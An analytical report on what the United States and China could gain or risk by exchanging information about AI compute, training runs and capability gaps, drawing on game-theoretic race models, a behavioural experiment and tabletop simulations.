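# Stability of information-sharing agreements on AI development between states with unequal capabilities

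## What states would exchange, and what makes the exchange stable

In an information exchange on AI development, states tell each other facts about the AI systems they are building, either regularly or when some event calls for it. For example, they might share how many AI chips they have and when they begin to train a large model. When the states are rivals and one is ahead, such an exchange might not last. The state with the more capable AI systems (the leader) may think it gives away more than it gets, and the state behind it (the follower) may not want to expose its weakness. Both may still want fewer surprises. Rivals have made such bargains before, notably over nuclear weapons, and VOA reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

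### The facts that could pass

Much of what states could report concerns compute, the computing power used for AI. Compute comes from AI chips, processors designed for the arithmetic that AI models need, and data centres house them by the thousand. Chips differ in performance, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used processor from the American firm Nvidia. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

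A training run is the large computation that produces a model. Its size is naturally stated in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, because the total is the same whether 10,000 chips work for 100 days or 100,000 work for ten. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training, and a large job might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Using a finished model takes much less hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

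Training is becoming less concentrated in one big run, though. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text (pre-training) and then train it further on specialised tasks (post-training). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers. Pre-training took an estimated 67% of their combined compute in early 2024 and should take 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share should rise from about 5% to 55%. An agreement to give notice only of pre-training runs would now miss most of the training.

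States could exchange at least six kinds of fact:

- notices of accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system abroad
- totals of compute
- the locations of large data centres
- notices of large training runs, before or after the event
- results of tests for dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking
- safety methods, meaning techniques for keeping a model under control

Governments do not hold most of these facts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government therefore has to collect the facts at home before it can make a declaration, its own report of what the agreement covers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious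 incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

An agreement to limit AI development requires far more of states than an agreement to share information, which doesn't oblige anyone to stop building. In Barnett's version, states ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP, gather their AI chips into monitored data centres, track where new chips go, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and let each other check compliance. A state can hardly trust such a ban without knowing where its rival's chips are, so a limit usually requires an exchange of information first. Barnett thinks slowing or steering development takes much the same monitoring as halting it.

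There are exceptions. Barnett grants that rules based on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety work, need less monitoring. A leading state can also slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could do this and probably stay ahead, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. But a state that does this still has to know how large its lead is.

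### How far apart the United States and China are

The gap is widest in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. The report also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. China relies more on weaker chips, so a declaration that counted chips would make it look nearly twice as strong as one that counted computing power.

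Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. It has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Electricity is the only input where China leads the United States, producing about twice as much. Qian argues that this helps little because China doesn't have enough advanced chips and memory to turn the extra power into compute.

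China's total compute is also hard to define. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute in data centres abroad, and about a third of the compute they could use to train the most advanced models. These figures come from a model, and ChinaTalk warns against taking them as exact. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. To declare its compute honestly, China would have to settle whether rented chips in Malaysia count, and disclose a large number of chips that American export rules were meant to keep out.

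Model quality is harder to measure because the result depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and run. It measures each model's lag as the number of months between its release and that of the earlier closed model it matched. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On one of the longer tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI says this estimate supports no conclusions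 about abilities other than hacking.

Even within hacking, a different test produced a weaker result. In the same month, the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

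The most useful measure of general ability is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. In a comparison that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap always between four and 14 months. (Epoch's smaller figure, an average gap of four months since January 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones.) Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, of late November 2026, reports Epoch's latest estimate, which puts China's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. On another composite index, by the firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model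 at that time scored 65 points and the best Chinese one 47.

Bloomberg Intelligence reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October. Its analyst Robert Lea put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. That figure rests on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. When the top models are this close, the difference in score is probably a poor measure of how many months of work separate them. Six to seven months looks like the best single estimate for late 2026, though it is more likely too small than too large, because Epoch dates models by public release and ChinaTalk estimates that American companies' habit of holding back their best models hides about two more months.

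Know-how means the people, the training data and the methods that turn compute into a good model. The United States leads here as well. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. But know-how, unlike chips, can leak, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese companies reject the charge.

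The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation has cut China's lag behind the United States by about 6.5 months. According to ChinaTalk's account of the reasoning, the top American companies have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, and past growth of ability with compute suggests that this should put them some 13 months ahead. Subtracting the 6.5 months leaves a gap close to the one that Epoch observes. The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is thin, and the real number could be quite different. If the estimate is even roughly right, copying has already removed about half of the lead that American chips should provide, and an American government will look hard at any exchange that might give away more.

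### Three tests of stability

An exchange is stable if it meets three conditions for both states. The participation condition is that each state expects to do better inside the agreement than outside it. The compliance condition is that each state expects to do better by reporting truthfully than by giving a false number or leaving a data centre off the list. The durability condition is that the first two continue to hold as circumstances change.

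A state can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a follower might gladly join to see the leader's figures while planning to hide some of its own, and a leader might be willing to keep any promise it made but see no reason to make one. At a panel that VOA covered, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said one source of trouble is that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A follower that expects to catch up in a year will judge an agreement by what it would be worth then.

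Circumstances in AI change quickly. The Korea Times noted that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could cut into a third of the compute they have for advanced training. The units an agreement uses also go out of date. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If an agreement required notice of every training run above 10^26 FLOP, then even at the slowest of those rates, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, without having to give notice.

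### The games behind the tests

Game theory can describe this more exactly. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the tables below, each state either reports truthfully or conceals. The leader's payoff comes first, and the numbers are illustrative.

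| Prisoner's dilemma | Follower reports | Follower conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reports | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Leader conceals | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower reports, the leader gets 3 by reporting and 4 by concealing. If the follower conceals, the leader gets 0 by reporting and 1 by concealing. The leader therefore does better by concealing whatever the follower does. The same is true of the follower, so in the only equilibrium both conceal and get 1. If each state would also get 1 without an agreement, an honest exchange passes the participation test, because each state gets 3 from it, but fails the compliance test, because either state could get 4 by concealing while the other reports.

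| Assurance game (stag hunt) | Follower reports | Follower conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reports | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Leader conceals | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance game, a state does best by reporting honestly if its partner does too. The difficulty is trust, because there are two equilibria, one where both report and one where both conceal. Suppose the leader thinks the follower will report with probability p. Reporting then brings the leader 4p on average, and concealing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), which is p + 2, so reporting is better when p is above two thirds. Evidence of the other side's honesty can therefore be enough to get both states to report, but it doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a state does better by concealing even if it is certain its rival will be honest.

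States with unequal capabilities may have different incentives to share information. If the leader has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the follower has those of an assurance game, the leader does better by concealing whatever the follower does. The follower would rather share if the leader also shared, but it foresees that the leader will conceal, so it conceals too and the exchange fails.

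Repetition can sustain honesty in a prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated game the states face the same choice every round, for example every quarter, and can respond to cheating in later rounds. Each state multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects both its impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose each state reports truthfully until it catches the other cheating, then conceals forever. Honesty then yields 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Cheating yields 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when δ is one third or more.

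If the leader gains less from the exchange, so that mutual honesty is worth 2 to it and still 3 to the follower, the same calculation gives the leader a threshold of two thirds. If both states see a 40% chance in every round that the exchange will end for political reasons, neither can have a δ above 0.6. That can be enough to keep the follower honest, but it is below the leader's threshold.

Repetition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it, because it is also an equilibrium for both states to conceal information in every round. The calculation also assumes that each state discovers cheating by the next round and that later rounds still matter. If one state secretly made an advance large enough to decide the race, the other would have no way to punish that state.

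## Whether knowing a rival's position makes the race safer

The game tables above are based on the assumption that both states gain when both report honestly. In practice, whether they do depends on how they use the information. A state that learns its rival is far behind may slow down and test its systems more carefully, but one that learns its rival is only weeks behind may skip the tests. Researchers who have modelled this choice find that disclosure makes some races safer and others more dangerous.

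### When the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first formal result on the question. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

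A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, a number from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, and μ determines how much that helps. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops its precautions can overtake any rival that keeps them. If μ is 3, the leader is often too far ahead to be overtaken this way.

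Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. The researchers thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when developers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. An information exchange moves states from the private setting towards the public one.

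In the public setting with two teams, suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and has chosen a safety level s. To draw level, the follower must choose s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − enmity) × s. The follower has no reason to compete if letting the leader win is worth at least as much as winning, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a gap of 0.4 takes 40% of full precautions, and a leader with a gap of 0.05 takes 5%.

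In the private setting, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x divided by (1 + enmity), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut the most corners, because they know they are probably behind. Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
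| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The race is safer when teams don't know each other's positions in all but one of the table's cases. At an enmity of 1 and a μ of 3, disclosure doubles the risk compared with the private setting. A disaster in the private setting usually needs a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ². In the public setting, the danger comes from two teams that happen to be close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. The exception is the case with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, where the teams are less hostile, cutting corners can achieve a lot, and disclosure makes the race safer.

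More competitors also increase the danger in the public setting. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. Even if two governments knew everything about each other, several companies could still be racing inside each country.

The model's weak point is its rule that the highest score is certain to win, which makes a lead of one day count as much as a lead of a year. Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind often finishes first.

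### When a lead only improves the odds

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a probability. Two states again have random capabilities x between 0 and μ and choose safety efforts s between 0 and 1. A state's performance k is

k = x − s

and the chance that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

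where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and m is decisiveness, which sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

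State 1's expected payoff is

s₁ × (chance that state 1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × (chance that state 2 wins)

where η is enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that η can be high for two different reasons. The states may be old rivals, or the technology may matter so much that losing the race would endanger a state's security. The United States took risks to beat Germany to the atomic bomb that it presumably wouldn't have taken to beat Britain. Even bitter enemies, on the other hand, have little reason to cut corners on a slightly better tank.

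Suppose m is 5 and both states put the same effort into safety. A leader that is 0.4 ahead has an 88% chance of winning, which rises to 92% if it cuts its safety effort by 0.1. For a leader that is only 0.05 ahead, the same cut raises the chance from 56% to 68%, a gain nearly three times as large.

A cut also makes a disaster more likely if the state wins, so whether it pays depends on enmity. Suppose both states start with a safety effort of 0.8, and one of them cuts to 0.7 while the other stays put. Its expected payoff changes as follows:

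| State that cuts | Payoff when η is 0.9 | Payoff when η is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, 0.4 ahead | 0.714 → 0.653 | 0.771 → 0.689 |
| Leader, 0.05 ahead | 0.485 → 0.501 | 0.695 → 0.655 |
| Follower, 0.05 behind | 0.395 → 0.429 | 0.665 → 0.639 |
| Follower, 0.4 behind | 0.166 → 0.193 | 0.589 → 0.586 |

When enmity is high, the leader loses by cutting corners if it is well ahead but gains if the race is close. Disclosure that reveals a close race therefore gives the leader an incentive to cut corners. The follower gains from cutting corners whether it is close behind or far behind. When enmity is low, neither state gains from doing so. This illustration does not solve for an equilibrium. Its starting effort of 0.8 is arbitrary, and it leaves out the other state's response to the cut, which the full model includes.

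Emery-Xu and colleagues solve for the equilibrium in the same three settings. The setting in which states know nothing is never more dangerous than the private one. Whether the public setting is safer than the private one depends on decisiveness. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, disclosure makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The example above, with m at 5, is just below that threshold. Disclosure there gives two states that turn out to be close a reason to cut corners, but it still lowers the risk on average across all the gaps that chance might produce.

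Disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close give up safety to win. The second effect fades quickly as the race becomes less decisive, because a little extra performance no longer gives near-equals much of an advantage, and both become more careful. In the private setting, caution rises much more slowly as decisiveness falls. The public setting can therefore be more dangerous than the private one when the race is decisive, and safer when it is not.

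High decisiveness alone does not make disclosure harmful. When m is infinite, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas apply. For an enmity of 0.9, they give a 49% chance of disaster in both the private and public settings when μ is 1.44. When μ is 3, the chance is 13% in the private setting and 27% in the public one. Disclosure does most harm when a small lead is decisive and the states, before disclosure, thought they might be far apart.

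In the races described so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, AI developers on both sides release one system after another, and the harm from a follower's accident can also cross borders. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also study races in which the loser's safety effort counts for up to half of the total. The risk rises in all three settings because each state benefits less from its own care and so takes less care, and because the loser, usually the weaker and less careful state, now adds to the danger. If such a race is also decisive, it can become extremely dangerous even when enmity is fairly low.

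Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with episodes from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. Their example of public information about a close rival is the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, which showed everyone what the Soviet Union could do. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but it launched a satellite four months later.

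Both cases fit the model loosely. They show how fast states built, but give little evidence of how much safety they gave up to do it. The formulas also leave out false claims, which were central to the missile case. In the public setting both states know the truth, whereas Khrushchev made a false claim that the Americans couldn't check. A false declaration about AI could do similar damage.

### Hostile followers

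In Emery-Xu and colleagues' public setting, the race becomes safer as the gap widens. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is less reassuring. In its model, the race unfolds over time, and each state's technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the follower may catch up. In every period, a state can deploy a version of the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win the race and the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

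If enmity is only moderate, the follower can accept the leader's victory. It has no reason to risk deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand, so it waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. A highly hostile follower that is behind but still capable can't accept losing, and it can win only by deploying early. A gap between hostile rivals therefore raises the risk, and the risk falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer has to gamble. A follower that is very far behind gives up, because it has almost no chance even if it cuts corners.

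The two models give different results for hostile rivals with a moderate gap between them. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' public setting, the gap is reassuring because the leader will probably win and can therefore be careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the danger comes from the follower, which may deploy a risky system before the leader finishes. Which model fits better depends on whether a follower can cause a shared disaster with a system that is behind the best one, and in AI it probably can. Hostile states making an agreement should therefore consider how the follower will respond to proof of a large lead before they treat that proof as reassuring.

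Stafford and colleagues also warn that exchanging safety methods may not make states safer. A safety improvement makes any given version of a technology less likely to fail, but it can also tempt a state to deploy a more powerful version than it otherwise would. This can cancel the benefit or even raise the total risk. The problem is worst when the states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions. It is also larger when enmity is low, because an improvement then has to be bigger before it reduces risk. A safety improvement is more likely to help between hostile states, which already cut corners.

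### What people do in simulated races

All of this assumes that states calculate like players in a model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against another. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

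The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect the choice, but neither prediction held.

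The main findings come from an analysis added later. The rival's last move predicted behaviour best. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. Falling behind mattered less. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%.

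The evidence for the effect of falling behind is weak, and the paper's title overstates it. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

The experiment also can't show whether disclosure helps, because every player could see the rival's progress throughout. Players reacted mainly to the rival's last move, which suggests that conduct matters, but in the formal models states learn only about capabilities. If governments behave at all similarly, a report that a rival has skipped its safety tests could lead others to skip theirs, and evidence that the rival is being careful could make the race safer even when the gap is small.

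A second source is the tabletop game Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 sessions they ran between 2020 and 2024. Small teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. They divide research effort between AI projects and take public or secret political actions until someone builds an AI that transforms society.

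When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, for example by breaking into its computers. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. No team delayed the final deployment because of safety worries, although the person running the game offered that choice almost every time.

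The attacks matter because the formal models leave them out. In those models, a follower that learns it is behind can either give up or take risks with its own technology. In the game, it could also sabotage the leader's technology, and public research was one way it learned that it needed to.

These results have serious limitations. The three people who ran the sessions also designed the game and wrote up the lessons. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and the groups came largely from circles already interested in AI risk. The game was meant to teach people about the dangers of an AI race. When teams signed a treaty, the person running the game could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to break the agreement, so the number of broken treaties partly reflects being asked.

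Neither the experiment nor the game can show how governments would behave. The online players took part for about 20 minutes with a few pounds at stake, and the players at the table had nothing to lose when their simulated world ended. Governments have intelligence agencies, domestic opponents and decades of dealings with the same rival, which might make them more or less careful than the players. The results are best used as a list of reactions that an agreement should account for, not as an estimate of how often each would occur.

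### What a designer should find out first

To judge how wide the gap is, someone designing an exchange needs to compare the leader's lead with the time that safety work takes. In the models, a gap is wide if the follower can't close it by giving up safety. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that China is six to seven months behind. If careful testing delays each new AI model by a month, a Chinese developer can't catch up by skipping it. If safety work took a year, skipping it could decide the race, and the same gap would count as narrow.

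The designer should also find out what each side already believes, because an exchange changes behaviour only if it changes beliefs. Officials in both countries can already read published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI, so a declaration that confirmed those estimates would probably change little. A surprising declaration would matter more. For example, if China revealed an unreleased model nearly as good as the best American one, both sides would have a new reason to hurry.

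It is harder to tell how decisive a small lead would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how sure governments are about where the research is going. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast with some accuracy when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily on the project and made safety a secondary concern.

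For AI, the designer could ask whether a lead helps a state extend that lead. If the best system speeds up work on the next one, a lead of a few months can become permanent, and m is high. If rivals can copy each advance within months, m is lower. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype can make a race look more decisive than it is, citing excitement about language models as an example. AI has advanced so much since then that the example is less reassuring now. Decisiveness can also rise while an agreement is in force, so an exchange that reduces risk when the states sign it may increase risk later, when they also have less time to respond to a breakout.

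The third thing to establish is how hostile the rivals are. In none of the models does higher enmity make a race safer, whatever the gap or the information setting. In practice, this means asking how much each government thinks it would lose if the other built powerful AI first and nothing went wrong. If the answer is "almost everything", the agreement's designer may do more good by reducing that fear than by improving the reports. After their 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Their judgement comes from watching games, but it fits the theory because such a guarantee would reduce how much a government loses if its rival wins the race.

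The case for exchanging facts about capability is strong when the gap between the two states is wide, a small lead is not decisive, and the two governments can tolerate each other's success. If the rivals are close and hostile, and a small lead is decisive, exchanging those facts could make an accident more likely. In the models, there is no similar reason to withhold notice of an accident, as long as the notice doesn't reveal how advanced the system was.

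These models can't be used to predict whether states would exchange information. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. compare races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which they don't, but both papers assume which of these conditions holds. Neither paper models whether a state would choose to disclose its position, or would do so truthfully.

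## Whether each state gains by taking part and reporting truthfully

A state gains from an exchange if the facts it learns are worth more to it than the facts it gives away. Only new facts count. Rivals already watch each other, so a state loses nothing by declaring a data centre that a rival's satellite has photographed.

Suppose an honest exchange would give the leader information worth 3 but require it to reveal secrets worth 4, so the leader stays out. If the follower's spies already have secrets that make up half the value of what the leader would reveal, the leader loses only 2 by joining, and it should join. But the leader rarely knows which secrets its rival has, so it may turn down an exchange that would have left it better off.

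### What each side would learn and give away

The United States can already judge the quality of many Chinese models, because their developers let anyone download them. It knows much less about China's chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, and an honest Chinese declaration would replace that estimate with a count. The declaration could also show how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

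The United States would give away little by declaring its own hardware. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would need data centres too large to hide, though this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites. Secrets about the models are more valuable. Test results for unreleased models would show China how far American companies had got, and perhaps which methods were worth copying.

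Some of this information may already have leaked. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of essays, Miles Brundage cites a finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably stopping skilled state hackers.

China would learn whether the United States was close to an advance that would leave China far behind, which is hard to tell from outside while companies hold back their best models. But an honest count of smuggled chips would help American officials find and close the smuggling routes. It would also show how much China depends on those chips, which could weaken its bargaining position in other disputes.

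How much China wants an exchange depends on its plans. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggests that China's leaders may be content to let the Americans build advanced AI first, expecting to obtain it through espionage and put it to better use. A state with that plan would value stolen methods more than declared totals.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because it doesn't talk or behave as if it were, at least in public. They warn that it may start racing if it comes to believe there is a race. If China isn't racing, it would gain by showing how little it is doing, provided the Americans believed it. But its public behaviour is weak evidence, because a government with a secret programme would try to look the same.

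Accident notices are the easiest to justify on both sides. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of an AI. They apply the same reasoning to sharing safety methods, noting that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sending an accident notice still has a drawback, because the state must admit a failure.

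### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Most writers on the AI race ask whether states would rather race or hold back, and what honest reports can achieve depends on the answer. As with the choice to report or conceal, evidence that a rival is holding back can be enough to persuade a state to do the same in an assurance game, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Competition becomes fiercer when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. Repetition could keep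 both states honest in the repeated game described earlier, but it intensifies competition in Root's model, so the designer of an agreement shouldn't assume that regular contact will produce trust.

Katzke and Futerman start from an assumption that many supporters of racing share, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, but they reach a different conclusion. They argue that, under this assumption, a state that races may provoke its rival to attack, lose control of an AI stronger than any army, or give the few people who control the AI enormous power over their own country. States that understand these dangers are in an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

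Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back brings it 10p on average, and racing brings 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11%, compared with two thirds in the assurance game set out earlier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on the rival could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

In another example, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% sure that China would too. Both examples are assurance games, but reports that were good enough in the first would be useless in the second.

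In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when each kind of game applies. In their model, two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI causes a disaster for both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from a disaster is C. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster can be far worse than losing to a hated rival.

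If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

and if its rival races, when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

P is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps, and equals 0.15 divided by σ, the uncertainty about the technology. With W at 1, so that the winner takes everything, and σ at 0.2, the formulas give the cost of disaster above which each state pauses:

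| Situation | Leader pauses above | Follower pauses above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, rival pauses | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Equal states, rival races | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Leader has a 73% chance of winning, rival pauses | any cost | 1.57 |
| Leader has a 73% chance of winning, rival races | 0.70 | 3.63 |

When the states are equal, both race if the cost is below 0.76, whatever they know about each other, and both pause if it is above 2.16. Between those values they play an assurance game, where the outcome depends on each state's confidence that the other will pause.

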